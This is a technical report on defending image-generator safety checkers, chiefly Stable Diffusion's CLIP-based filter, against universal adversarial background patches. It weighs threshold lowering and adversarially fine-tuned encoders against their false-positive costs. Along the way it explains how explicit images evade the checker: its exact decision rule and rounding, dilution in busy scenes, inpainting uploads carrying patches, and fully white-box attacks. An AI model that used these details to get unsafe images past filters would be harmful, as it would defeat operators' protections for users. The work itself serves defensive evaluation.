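# Defending text-to-image safety checkers against universal adversarial patches, and the cost in false positives

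## How image safety checkers work and what a background patch does to them

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Services built on these models usually also run a safety checker, an image classifier that inspects each finished picture and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Operators call unsafe pictures NSFW ("not safe for work"), which covers sexual, violent and otherwise disallowed content. Each operator decides what content to allow, and a picture that contains only allowed content is called a benign image.

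Like other neural network classifiers, a safety checker can misclassify inputs designed to fool it. One way to make such an input is to add a universal adversarial patch, a single fixed pattern that changes how a classifier labels many different images. A background patch is one placed outside the part of the image that carries the unsafe content, so a person can still see that content. Operators have several possible defences, but most also change, to some degree, how the checker treats unaltered images. The number of benign images a defence blocks therefore matters as much as the number of attacks it stops.

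### Where the checker sits

*Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan et al., 2025), a survey of safety work on diffusion models (the family of image generators that includes Stable Diffusion), describes two widely used controls that don't change the generator's parameters. A prompt filter screens the request before the image is generated, and a safety checker examines the image afterwards. The safety checker is there because generators can readily produce unsafe images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen et al., 2024), a benchmark of image safety classifiers, cites an earlier measurement in which text-to-image models produced unsafe content 16% to 51% of the time when users deliberately tried to mislead them.

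Commercial services now stack several such checks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first compares the request with the company's policy. A separate monitor, which OpenAI trained to reason about prompts and pictures together, then examines all the text and images that go into the generator, and the output before the user sees it. In this report, "safety checker" refers only to the output check.

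In ordinary text-to-image generation, the user influences the pixels only through the prompt. For inpainting, the user also uploads an image and marks a region, which the model regenerates to fit the prompt. The checker receives the result as one whole image, so its input includes pixels the user supplied, and these can contain a background patch.

All of this concerns hosted services, because anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can delete the checker instead of fooling it.

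### The decision rule in Stable Diffusion's checker

Stable Diffusion is an openly released image generator, and its safety checker is the one researchers know best, though its makers did not document it. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the checker's rule from the source code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. The checker uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP represents an image or a text as a long list of numbers called an embedding, and its training moves the embedding of a picture closer to that of a caption that fits it. The embedding of the word "nudity" should therefore be close to the embeddings of pictures of nudity.

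The checker stores embeddings for a set of unsafe concepts and measures how close each new picture comes to them. Its yardstick is cosine similarity. For an image embedding u and a concept embedding c,

cos(u, c) = (u · c) / (|u| |c|)

which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they stand at right angles. Length drops out, and only direction counts. A copy of the checker's code from Hugging Face, the company whose software library distributes it, gives the remaining steps:

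1. CLIP's image encoder turns the whole picture into one embedding.
2. The checker computes the similarity between that embedding and three "special care" concepts, each with a threshold of its own. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the checker sets an adjustment a to 0.01. Otherwise a stays at 0.
3. For each of 17 unsafe concepts, it computes a score: the similarity, minus that concept's threshold, plus a.
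4. If any of the 17 scores is above zero, the checker replaces the picture with a black one.

A match with a special care concept has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. It doesn't block a picture by itself, but a picture that would have passed narrowly may now fail. The code also rounds each score to three decimals before the comparison, so a picture can exceed a threshold by a few ten-thousandths and still pass.

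The checker's code contains 20 concepts, of which 17 can block a picture and three can only make the test stricter. Qu and colleagues give the total as 20, while *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) gives 17 for the same checker.

The developers released the concepts as embeddings, without the words behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 refer to sexual content or nudity, and the three special care concepts all stand for depictions of children. The list does not include violence or gore, and in Rando and colleagues' trials the checker let violent pictures through even without an attack. Results on "NSFW images" with this checker therefore apply only to sexual images, and a defence against patches would not make the checker detect anything else.

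Leu and colleagues point out that the checker involves no training of its own. CLIP stays frozen, and the concepts and thresholds are constants. Other checkers train a small classifier on CLIP's embeddings or prompt a general vision-language model to judge the image. Some, such as the model in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), return a score for each category of harm and an overall flag.

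### Why a small area can change the verdict

The checker encodes the whole image, including the unsafe content and the background, as a single embedding. Its rule uses only that embedding, so it cannot evaluate one part of the image separately.

Rando and colleagues showed that explicit images can evade the checker even without an adversarial pattern. If a scene has many details and only some of them are sexual, its embedding lies quite far from that of a word such as "nudity" on its own. They call this effect dilution. In one of their examples, an explicit figure in a busy street scene evaded the checker about half the time. A human moderator would object to that picture as much as to a close-up, since one explicit element makes an image explicit.

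An addition to a picture need not resemble anything safe to lower the picture's similarity to an unsafe concept, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose the similarity is 0.22 and the threshold is 0.20 (both numbers are invented), so the checker blocks the picture. Now suppose something else in the frame adds a component to the embedding that is half as long as the original embedding and at right angles to both it and the concept. The dot product with the concept, and so the signal for the unsafe content, stays the same. But the embedding grows longer by a factor of √1.25, or about 1.12, so the similarity falls to 0.22 / 1.12, just under 0.197, and the picture passes. CLIP does not really add up the parts of a picture this simply, and the calculation does not show how large an area a patch would need to cover.

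A small region can also make the checker block an image. Leu and colleagues examined benign photographs that this checker had flagged, using RISE, a method that hides random regions of an image and records how the prediction changes. In some cases the responsible region was a sausage, a banana or the hole of a donut. The two other classifiers in the audit, which learn from labelled examples, did not flag the same photographs. So an object that fills a small part of the frame can push one of the 17 similarities over its threshold, and it seems reasonable to infer that a pattern of similar size could push one back under.

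The checker blocks an image if even one similarity exceeds its threshold, so an attack has to bring every such similarity back below its threshold. This is harder when an explicit picture matches several related concepts at once, as it may well do. In practice, the rule has offered little protection. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (2025) reports that, over 61 test cases, a single reusable background patch evaded this checker about 95% to 98% of the time, compared with averages of about 33% and 18% for two checkers it was not built to evade.

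With 61 cases, each picture shifts a percentage by 1.6 points, so differences of a few points would mean little. The gap between the first figure and the other two is far too wide to be noise. No published experiment appears to have tested a defence against such a patch on an image safety checker. Evidence about defences has to come from work on patches against ordinary object classifiers or on other kinds of attack on safety checkers, and applying those results here is always an inference.

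### Patches and small perturbations

How far such an inference holds depends a good deal on the kind of attack. Most research on adversarial inputs has studied small perturbations rather than patches. Wei and colleagues describe the usual adversarial attack as a search for small, often imperceptible changes that cause large errors. These changes are spread over the whole image, and each pixel is altered by no more than a fixed small amount. If a colour value runs from 0 to 255, the limit might be 8 steps. A person comparing the original and altered images would probably notice no difference.

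A patch reverses both conditions. It changes few pixels, but can change them by any amount, even from black to white. Let d(p) be the change at pixel p. A small perturbation satisfies |d(p)| ≤ ε at every pixel, for some small ε. A patch satisfies d(p) = 0 outside a limited area, with no bound inside it. People can usually see a patch, but this does not necessarily make the attack weaker, because no person looks at the picture before the checker does.

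Defences tend to assume either that each pixel changes only slightly or that the attack is confined to a small area. Training an encoder to keep its output stable when every pixel changes by up to 8 steps does not protect it against a patch that changes the pixels in one corner by 200. Covering part of the image might remove a patch entirely, but it would leave a small perturbation in place everywhere else. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the attack is specified. Qu and colleagues found most image safety classifiers more vulnerable on AI-generated images than on real photographs, under the same limit on the size of the perturbation. That finding is a useful warning for text-to-image services, but we can't infer from it how those classifiers would perform against patches.

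Either kind of attack can be specific to one image or universal. A universal attack only has to be made once, and other people can then apply it to new pictures without knowing how it works. For a service with many users, that is probably the more worrying property, though a pattern that never changes also gives a defender something definite to look for.

### Counting the errors

A checker can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

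- The false positive rate is the share of benign images that the checker blocks.
- The miss rate is the share of unsafe images that it passes. Its complement, the share of unsafe images that the checker catches, is called recall.

Lowering the checker's threshold makes it block more images, both safe and unsafe, so the miss rate falls and the false positive rate rises. Leu and colleagues therefore warn that a low false positive rate is not an achievement if it comes from letting unsafe images through. A successful patch raises the miss rate only on images that carry it, so an operator who tests the checker on images without the patch would see the same two rates as before.

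Published figures are easy to misread because their denominators vary. In a test of its image service on prompts written to provoke violations, OpenAI reports that 77.0% ended in a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% ended in an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The last figure is a share of all prompts, so it is not the safeguards' miss rate. On the generous assumption that every blocked prompt would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, the miss rate for the safeguards as a whole is 1.09 out of 22.99, or 4.7%. The same calculation for the sexual category gives about 0.6%. OpenAI adds that the test does not reflect how often such prompts occur in real traffic, and the results include no false positive rate.

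Leu and colleagues measured the false positive rate of Stable Diffusion's checker on three sets of photographs that they took to be free of NSFW content. The checker wrongly flagged 131 of 11,685 pictures without people (1.12%), 144 of 11,628 from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes (1.24%), and 520 of 11,106 from Google Conceptual Captions (GCC), which gathers images from the web automatically (4.68%). GCC's selection is looser, so some of those 520 may have been borderline. The rates may differ for generated pictures. They report no miss rate, partly because reliable NSFW datasets are lacking and partly because downloading them raises ethical concerns.

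The rate also varies with who is in the picture. On GCC it was 9.1% for pictures of children and 4.0% for pictures of adults aged 30 to 64. Across the classifiers in the audit, many of the flagged children were babies in diapers or without clothes. The special care rule would also raise the rate for children, though Leu and colleagues leave the cause open. Rando and colleagues found that the checker blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced him with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

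Rates of one or five per cent sound tolerable. Whether they are depends on the base rate, the share of all images that are unsafe in the first place. The quantity to watch is precision, the share of blocked images that really are unsafe. With base rate b, miss rate m and false positive rate f,

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The table covers a hypothetical service that generates 100,000 images and whose checker misses 10% of the unsafe ones. It applies two of the audit's false positive rates to two base rates. The base rates and the miss rate are invented for the example.

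| Unsafe images | False positive rate | Unsafe images blocked | Benign images blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 1.24% | 900 | 1,228 | 42% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 4.68% | 900 | 4,633 | 16% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 1.24% | 90 | 1,239 | 7% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 4.68% | 90 | 4,675 | 2% |

Even in the first row, most of the pictures the checker blocks are benign. When unsafe images become ten times rarer, precision falls sharply, because the checker still wrongly blocks about the same number of pictures. That number barely changes because nearly all the traffic was already benign.

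Images with a patch are presumably rarer still, so the additional benign images a defence blocks can far outnumber the patched images it catches. Suppose that ten of the 100,000 images carry a patch, and that a new defence stops all ten but raises the false positive rate by one percentage point. At a base rate of 1%, 99,000 of the images are benign, so the defence blocks 990 more of them, or 99 for every patched image it catches.

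## Lowering the threshold of Stable Diffusion's built-in checker

The easiest defence against a background patch is to block at a lower score. An operator of Stable Diffusion's checker can do this by changing numbers in the code, without a new model or training data. The 17 thresholds that Rando and colleagues list run from 0.18, for the concept "sexual", to 0.22, and raising the adjustment a in the checker's decision rule lowers all of them together. If a starts at 0.02 instead of 0, the checker also blocks every picture that scores less than 0.02 below a threshold.

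The special care rule then needs a correction because it sets a to 0.01 rather than adding 0.01. A checker that starts at 0.02 would therefore test a picture that matches a depiction of a child less strictly than other pictures.

### What a lower threshold blocks

If a patch lowers an unsafe picture's score by d, a picture that used to exceed the threshold by m now gets past the checker whenever d is larger than m. To catch it again, the threshold has to fall by slightly more than d − m. In the toy calculation given earlier, the similarity fell from 0.22 to just under 0.197 against a threshold of 0.20, so a cut of 0.004 would be enough. For pictures that only just exceeded the threshold, the cut has to be almost d. To restore the old miss rate on patched images, an operator therefore has to lower the threshold by d.

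Benign images carry no patch, so their scores do not change. The checker now blocks every benign image that scores between the new threshold and the old one.

How many that is depends on how benign scores are spread. As an illustration, suppose they follow a normal distribution and the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. With Φ(z) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, the false positive rate after a cut of k standard deviations is

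1 − Φ(2.33 − k)

At its original threshold, the checker blocks 1% of benign images. Lowering the threshold by one standard deviation raises that to 9.2%, and lowering it by two raises it to 37%. The second step adds far more false positives than the first because the threshold moves out of the thin tail of benign images' scores and into the range where many more of them lie.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, so the percentages are only an illustration. The verdict depends on whichever of 17 similarities is highest relative to its threshold, and benign pictures with a lot of bare skin may well form a separate cluster. The acceleration should still appear wherever benign scores have a single peak and the threshold starts well above it.

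The value of d describes a patch made against the old threshold, but an adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces) would target the new one. This is harder because the similarity has to fall further. However, lowering the threshold adds only a fixed margin, and it raises the false positive rate on benign images whether or not anyone attacks.

### Whose pictures the checker already rejects

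Lowering the threshold would first block the benign images that now score just below it, and the benign images the checker already blocks give some idea of what these look like. Leu and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion's checker and two other classifiers at fixed thresholds on unattacked photographs of people. Earlier annotators had labelled the people by perceived gender, skin tone and age, and Leu and colleagues kept only photographs in which everyone had the same label.

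On GCC, the more loosely selected web collection, Stable Diffusion's checker wrongly flagged 5.5% of pictures of women and 4.1% of pictures of men. On MSCOCO, both rates were just over 1.2%. The rates differed more by skin tone, at 5.2% for lighter skin and 1.6% for darker skin on GCC, and 1.6% and 0.7% respectively on MSCOCO. People aged 15 to 29 had a rate of 6.8%, between the rates for children and for adults aged 30 to 64. The rate for people over 64 was 5.8%, but this is based on only 223 pictures, of which 13 were flagged.

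Replacing the checker might not spread the errors more fairly. One of the other classifiers, which the dataset organisation LAION trained on CLIP embeddings, flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, but on GCC it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. The third, a convolutional network, flagged between 0.4% and 0.6% of the pictures in all three collections. It may simply be lenient, since the audit did not measure how many unsafe pictures the classifiers missed.

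Some of the concepts in Stable Diffusion's checker look more error-prone than others. Rando and colleagues examined examples of harmless swimsuit pictures that the checker had blocked. All of these exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some came close to the thresholds for "uncensored" and "18+". These words express a judgement about a picture rather than naming something visible in it. Abstract images have also matched a special care concept and "nude". An operator could lower the thresholds only for concrete concepts such as "naked", though this would need testing.

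The audit gives one false positive rate per collection, at one threshold. The table shows how lowering that threshold might change each rate. The estimates assume a normal distribution, so each measured rate can be converted into the threshold's distance from the mean and recalculated for a lower threshold. Only the second column contains measured rates.

| Benign photographs | Measured rate | Cut of half a standard deviation | Cut of one standard deviation |
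|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 1.24% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| GCC | 4.68% | 12.0% | 24.9% |
| GCC, children only | 9.13% | 20.2% | 37.0% |

If this is roughly right, lowering the threshold would add the most false positives for the groups whose harmless pictures the checker already blocks most often. Lowering it by one standard deviation would block another 28 in every 100 harmless pictures of children, compared with about nine more in every 100 from MSCOCO.

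The gap between children and adults hints at how much similarity one standard deviation represents. If scores are normally distributed, 9.1% and 4.0% lie about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the special care rule explained the whole gap, its 0.01 of similarity would equal 0.4 standard deviations, and offsetting a patch that lowered scores by 0.024 would require lowering the threshold by about one standard deviation. This is only a rough guess, because bare skin may account for part of the gap and some pictures of children may not trigger the rule.

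### Misses and wrongful refusals side by side

To choose a threshold, an operator also needs the miss rate of the same system. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured both false positives and misses for whole image services. They used a language model to write harmless prompts that sound risky, such as a request for a video game scene about smuggling, and then to rewrite them as harmful ones. Their main test used 1,800 benign and 1,785 harmful prompts in nine categories. The systems tested included Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with the CLIP-based checker attached. DALL-E 3 appears twice because it behaved differently through its API than through ChatGPT.

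| System | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused, sexual category | Harmful prompts refused, sexual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with checker | 2.0% | 3.0% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| DALL-E 3 (API) | 18.5% | 57.2% | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL-E 3 (ChatGPT) | 51.7% | 76.3% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

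Safer systems tended to refuse more benign prompts (rank correlation 0.898). This correlation compares different products, so it doesn't show what happens when one checker's threshold changes. The product most like a stricter Stable Diffusion checker is probably FLUX1.1 Pro, which also relies on checking the finished image. Cheng and colleagues set it to its lowest safety tolerance, and it stopped nearly every harmful sexual prompt and 62% of the benign ones that sounded sexual.

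The table also shows that DALL-E 3, through the API, refused fewer benign prompts and more harmful ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro. Lowering a threshold can't improve both error rates, because it reduces one by increasing the other. Improving both requires a filter that better separates harmful prompts from benign ones. In DALL-E 3's case, a language model that reads the prompt probably does much of the filtering, and it would not detect a patch in an uploaded picture.

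The team deliberately chose hard benign prompts, keeping those that another model, Chameleon-7B, often refused, so these refusal rates don't measure false positives on ordinary traffic. Some of Stable Diffusion's few refusals may also have been correct, because three vision-language models, voting by majority, judged that 10.8% of the benign prompts led it to produce something harmful.

The sexual category is the fair test of how much the checker misses, because the checker's concepts cover only sexual content. The checker blocked the pictures from 16.5% of the harmful prompts in this category, and another 23.2% produced pictures that the judges considered safe. The remaining 60.3% produced harmful pictures that the user would have seen. Even if every blocked picture was harmful, the checker missed 79% of the harmful pictures (60.3 out of 76.8).

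The miss rate looks much better on older material. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images. On sexual prompts, the checker cut the share of unsafe images from 23% to 8%, which implies a miss rate of about 35%. On violent prompts, it cut the share only from 32% to 28%. Two automatic classifiers judged the images, and they may count different images as unsafe than the judges in *OVERT* would.

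Without any patch, roughly a third to four fifths of sexual images pass the checker, depending on the model, the prompts and the judge. This is a reason for a lower threshold, which would catch some of these images as well as patched ones.

Commercial developers publish less about false positives. OpenAI reports that 2.07% of adversarial sexual prompts resulted in the user seeing an unsafe picture with ChatGPT Images 2.0, compared with 0.52% with the main 2.5 model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The share blocked rose only from 87.6% to 89.1%. Without a rate of wrongful refusals for either version, outsiders can't tell whether the newer model also refuses more harmless requests.

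### The cost rule, and why a patch breaks it

Decision theory has a standard answer to where a threshold should lie. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general principle: choose the label with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. For a safety checker, let p be the probability that a picture is unsafe, c_fp the cost of a false positive and c_miss the cost of a miss. Blocking the picture has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_fp, since the block is a mistake only if the picture is benign. Passing it has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

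p > c_fp / (c_fp + c_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the operator should block any picture with more than a 1/21 (4.8%) chance of being unsafe, even though some of those pictures are very probably harmless. *VisionGuard* (Srivathsan, Lighittha and colleagues, 2026) applied the same rule to a CLIP-based NSFW classifier, treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false positive, which gives a cut-off of 10%.

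In this form, the rule assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that all errors of one kind are equally harmful. Neither assumption is quite true of images, where a miss could be a mild nude or illegal material. An operator can account for these differences by setting a separate cut-off for each category.

The rule also needs p to be calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 5% of pictures with a p of 5% really are unsafe. Stable Diffusion's checker computes similarity scores rather than probabilities, so a score of 0.20 doesn't mean a 20% chance of nudity. Someone would first have to use labelled pictures to fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities, as Srivathsan and colleagues did for their classifier.

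Such a curve applies only at the base rate used to compute it. Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive and 1% of pictures are unsafe. The checker should then block a picture if its score is at least five times as common among unsafe pictures as among benign ones. If only 0.1% are unsafe, the score has to be at least 50 times as common. With the same weighting of errors, the threshold is therefore higher on a service with a smaller share of unsafe pictures.

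A patch lowers p, the checker's estimate of the probability that a picture is explicit. If a false positive counts as a loss of 1 and a missed explicit picture as a loss of 20, a patch that lowers p from 60% to 2% for an explicit picture makes the expected loss appear to be 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 for passing it and 0.98 for blocking it. The checker therefore passes the picture, and the actual loss is 20. The formula is still correct, but the patch has made p inaccurate.

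Checking the calibration would not reveal the problem. Suppose the checker gives 10,000 pictures a probability p of 2% of being unsafe, and 200 of them are unsafe, as expected. If ten unsafe pictures with patches also get a p of 2%, the unsafe share rises to 210 out of 10,010, or 2.1%. The probabilities are still almost exactly right on average, but they are wrong for every patched picture.

In the hypothetical service with 100,000 images, 1,000 are unsafe and ten of those carry a patch. If the patch lowers scores by one standard deviation, lowering the threshold by the same amount raises the false positive rate from 1% to 9.2%, assuming normally distributed scores, and blocks about 8,100 more benign images. If the lower threshold catches only the ten patched images, it blocks about 810 more benign images for each one caught. If it also catches every ordinary miss, about 100 at the assumed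 miss rate of 10%, the figure falls to about 74.

Both are well above 20. Even in the favourable case, only 1.3% of the newly blocked pictures are unsafe. That is below the 4.8% cut-off, so by that rule the operator should let them all through, including those with patches. The answer changes if missing one unsafe picture is as bad as wrongly blocking hundreds of safe ones, as it may be for the worst material, or if patches become common.

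Human review improves the trade somewhat. Srivathsan and colleagues add it as a third option, with half the penalty of a false positive. Under their penalties, review beats both passing and blocking when p is between 5.6% (0.5/9) and 50%. A reviewer would recognise the unsafe content despite the patch. But the picture with a p of 2% reaches a reviewer only if the operator also lowers the bottom of that range, which sends the same 8,100 benign images to review. Because reviewing a benign image carries half the penalty of blocking it, the break-even ratios fall to roughly 400 and 38.

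## An adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoder for NSFW detection

Lowering the threshold doesn't stop an attack from shifting an unsafe picture's score, but retraining the encoder can reduce the shift. The standard method is adversarial training, which teaches a model to handle attacked examples correctly. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP encoders trained this way as detectors of pornographic images, using small perturbations rather than patches as attacks. They measured errors on benign images as well as attacked ones, so their results show how the added robustness affects false positives.

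### How the fine-tuning works

The method is called FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), and it comes from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*. It trains a copy of CLIP's image encoder and keeps the original as a reference. For each training image x, FARE searches for an altered version z, with every pixel changed by at most ε, whose embedding lies as far as possible from the original encoder's embedding of x. It then adjusts the copy to shorten that distance. If φ is the encoder in training and φ₀ the original, FARE minimises

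L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all z with |z − x| ≤ ε at every pixel

The copy therefore learns to give an attacked image the embedding that CLIP gave the clean one. Because z can also be the clean image, the loss can be small only if the copy keeps clean images' embeddings close to CLIP's.

This matters for a safety checker because its other parts, whether stored concepts or a trained classifier, depend on the original embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small movements of the embedding can cause only small changes in similarity. For any text embedding c,

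|cos(φ(x), c) − cos(φ₀(x), c)| ≤ 2‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / ‖φ₀(x)‖

Small differences in similarity matter in Stable Diffusion's checker, whose special care rule changes the thresholds by only 0.01. For the bound to guarantee that no similarity changes by more than 0.01, the distance between the new and old embeddings could be at most 0.5% of the old embedding's length. FARE doesn't guarantee this. An operator who put a FARE encoder into that checker would probably have to choose new thresholds, and Croce and colleagues did not try this.

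The fine-tuning takes two passes over ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. FARE ignores the labels, whereas an older method, TeCoA, uses them to train the encoder to match attacked images to the right ImageNet class name. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that TeCoA's approach can badly distort the embeddings of anything outside ImageNet's classes, which would be a serious fault in an encoder meant to recognise pornography.

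FARE also loses some accuracy on unaltered images, and the loss grows with ε. Schlarmann and colleagues put their encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and averaged its scores on four tasks. On unaltered images, the average was 76.2 with the original CLIP, 71.1 with a FARE encoder trained at ε = 2/255 (two steps on the 255-step colour scale) and 65.0 with one trained at 4/255, the value Croce and colleagues used for training. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0, 20.1 and 26.3, respectively.

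### A detector that compares pictures with pictures

Croce and colleagues built a detector that compares a picture with other pictures, rather than with words as Stable Diffusion's checker does. They took 500 neutral, 500 pornographic and 500 suggestive images from a public dataset, using the suggestive ones as a buffer for uncertain cases. The detector computes the cosine similarity between a new picture and each of these 1,500 references and assigns the class of the closest one, so it doesn't need a threshold or a trained classifier.

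The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, twice the limit used in the fine-tuning. The attacker knew the encoder but not the reference pictures, which is plausible because many services use public encoders and would keep their reference sets private.

The table compares three versions of the same encoder, all built on the ConvNeXt-B architecture.

| Encoder | Benign images labelled unsafe | Benign images labelled suggestive | Unsafe images caught, no attack | Unsafe images caught under attack |
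|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 4.0% | 6.6% | 91.6% | 4.2% |
| FARE | 7.2% | 4.2% | 92.2% | 75.0% |
| TeCoA | 16.8% | 9.0% | 79.0% | 70.4% |

FARE raised the share of attacked unsafe images that the detector caught from 4.2% to 75.0%. The share of benign images labelled unsafe rose from 4.0% to 7.2%, but the share labelled neutral fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%, because fewer benign images were labelled suggestive.

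On this data, the robust encoder therefore nearly doubles the false positive rate for a service that allows suggestive images, but raises it only from 10.6% to 11.4% for one that blocks them. For the stricter service, it also raises the share of attacked unsafe images blocked from 11.0% to 81.4%.

TeCoA did much worse on benign images, as expected from the argument about labels. With a different architecture, ViT-B/16, a TeCoA encoder caught only 32.2% of unsafe images even without an attack. A FARE encoder with that architecture caught 74.4% of attacked unsafe images, compared with 4.0% for the original encoder, while the share of benign images labelled unsafe rose from 5.6% to 7.4%. FARE also raised the share of attacked unsafe images caught by DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, from 12.7% to 67.1%.

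Further training doesn't always help. After Croce and colleagues tuned the FARE encoder on people's judgements of which images look alike, it detected slightly more of the attacked unsafe images (78.8%) but fewer of the unattacked ones (85.0%), and it labelled 10.8% of benign images unsafe.

A defence can look robust only because the test attack was weak. Croce and colleagues checked for this on another task, deciding which of two pictures is more like a third. Running the attack for up to 1,000 steps barely lowered the FARE encoder's accuracy. A different attack, which makes 5,000 queries and needs no access to the encoder's internals, caused no further failures. A weak attack is therefore unlikely to explain the NSFW results either, though an attacker who also had the reference pictures would presumably do better.

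### Adding the robust encoder to an existing detector

LAION's NSFW detector is a small model on top of a CLIP encoder. According to its page, *CLIP based NSFW Detector*, it returns a score between 0 and 1. Croce and colleagues compared it with their own detector, leaving out the suggestive class so that both classified pictures as either safe or unsafe. They also tested a combination that blocks a picture if either detector classifies it as unsafe.

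| Checker | False positive rate | Miss rate, no attack | Attacked unsafe images caught | Attacked benign images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 1.8% | 0.4% | 28.2% | 13.1% |
| Nearest picture, original CLIP | 4.6% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Nearest picture, FARE | 7.8% | 1.6% | 82.8% | 56.4% |
| LAION detector or FARE | 10.4% | 0.2% | 91.0% | 9.3% |

The published false-positive rate for the combined rule, 10.4%, is inconsistent with the rates for the two detectors. If the LAION detector wrongly blocks 1.8% of benign images and the FARE detector 7.8%, a rule that blocks whatever either one blocks can wrongly block at most 9.6%, even if the two never make the same mistake. The description of the rule doesn't explain the difference. The published figure may be an error, or the combined run may have used slightly different images or settings. If the separate rates are right,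 the true figure is between 7.8% and 9.6%.

The samples are also small. Croce and colleagues describe test sets of 1,000 images for the two classes, and every percentage for unattacked images is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 images in each class. If so, 1.8% is nine images, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.4%, and 10.4% is 52 images, with an interval of about 8% to 13.4%. The rise in false positives is clearly real, but its exact size is uncertain.

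Croce and colleagues treat 91.0% as a lower bound on the share of unsafe images caught when an attacker has the same strength and knowledge. They attacked each detector separately and counted an unsafe image as caught if at least one detector withstood the attack. A real attacker has to fool both detectors with a single image, which is harder.

The attack on the LAION detector used its CLIP encoder but not the small model on top. When the attack used both, it succeeded on every unsafe image. LAION distributes the small model publicly, so attackers may have it if an operator uses it unchanged. Against an attack that uses both, the LAION detector would catch no unsafe images, and the combination would catch about as many as the FARE detector alone (82.8%) while still producing the false positives of both.

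### The price of each additional catch

Suppose that a service generates a million images, of which 1% are unsafe, and that attackers have altered a tenth of the unsafe ones. That makes 990,000 benign images, 9,000 ordinary unsafe ones and 1,000 attacked ones. Applying the measured rates gives these totals:

| Checker | Unsafe images blocked | Benign images blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
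| LAION detector | 9,246 | 17,820 | 34% |
| Nearest picture, original CLIP | 8,988 | 45,540 | 16% |
| Nearest picture, FARE | 9,684 | 77,220 | 11% |
| LAION detector or FARE | 9,892 | 102,960 | 9% |

The combination catches 646 more unsafe images than the LAION detector but also blocks 85,140 more benign ones, or about 132 for each additional unsafe image caught. Using the possible range of 7.8% to 9.6% instead of the doubtful 10.4% lowers that ratio to between 92 and 120, which hardly changes the conclusion.

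The number of extra false positives per extra catch depends heavily on how common attacks are. If attackers alter every unsafe image, the combination catches 6,280 more than the LAION detector for the same 85,140 extra false positives, or about 14 per catch. If attackers alter only a share q of the unsafe images, it catches 20 + 6,260q more. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, as in the earlier example, the combination is worth using only when q exceeds about 68%. Few services are likely to face that many attacks. The ratio also falls when more images are unsafe. If 10% of the images were unsafe and a tenth of those were attacked, there would be about 12 extra false positives per extra catch.

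The robust encoder causes only part of the increase in false positives. The LAION and FARE detectors use different encoders, but they also classify images differently. LAION's detector uses a classifier trained on 240,000 examples, while FARE's finds the nearest match in a small set of reference pictures. With this nearest-picture method, the original CLIP encoder has a false positive rate of 4.6%. Switching from LAION's detector to the nearest-picture method therefore accounts for 2.8 percentage points of the increase from 1.8% to 7.8%, and the robust encoder accounts for the other 3.2.

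Comparing the two nearest-picture detectors isolates the encoder's effect on false positives. In the example, FARE catches 696 more unsafe images than the original CLIP but blocks 31,680 more benign ones, or about 46 for each additional unsafe image caught. If every unsafe image is attacked, that ratio drops to about four. An operator might therefore do better by training a classifier like LAION's on a FARE encoder instead of relying on a small set of reference pictures. Croce and colleagues kept the set small because storing large numbers of NSFW images on their servers is problematic, and they expect that the results could improve.

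The study also doesn't compare the detectors at equal false positive rates. The LAION detector returns a score, so an operator could lower its threshold until it too blocks 7.8% of benign images. It would then catch more than 28.2% of attacked images, though the published numbers are not enough to calculate how many more. Part of the robust encoder's advantage over the LAION detector may therefore come from being stricter.

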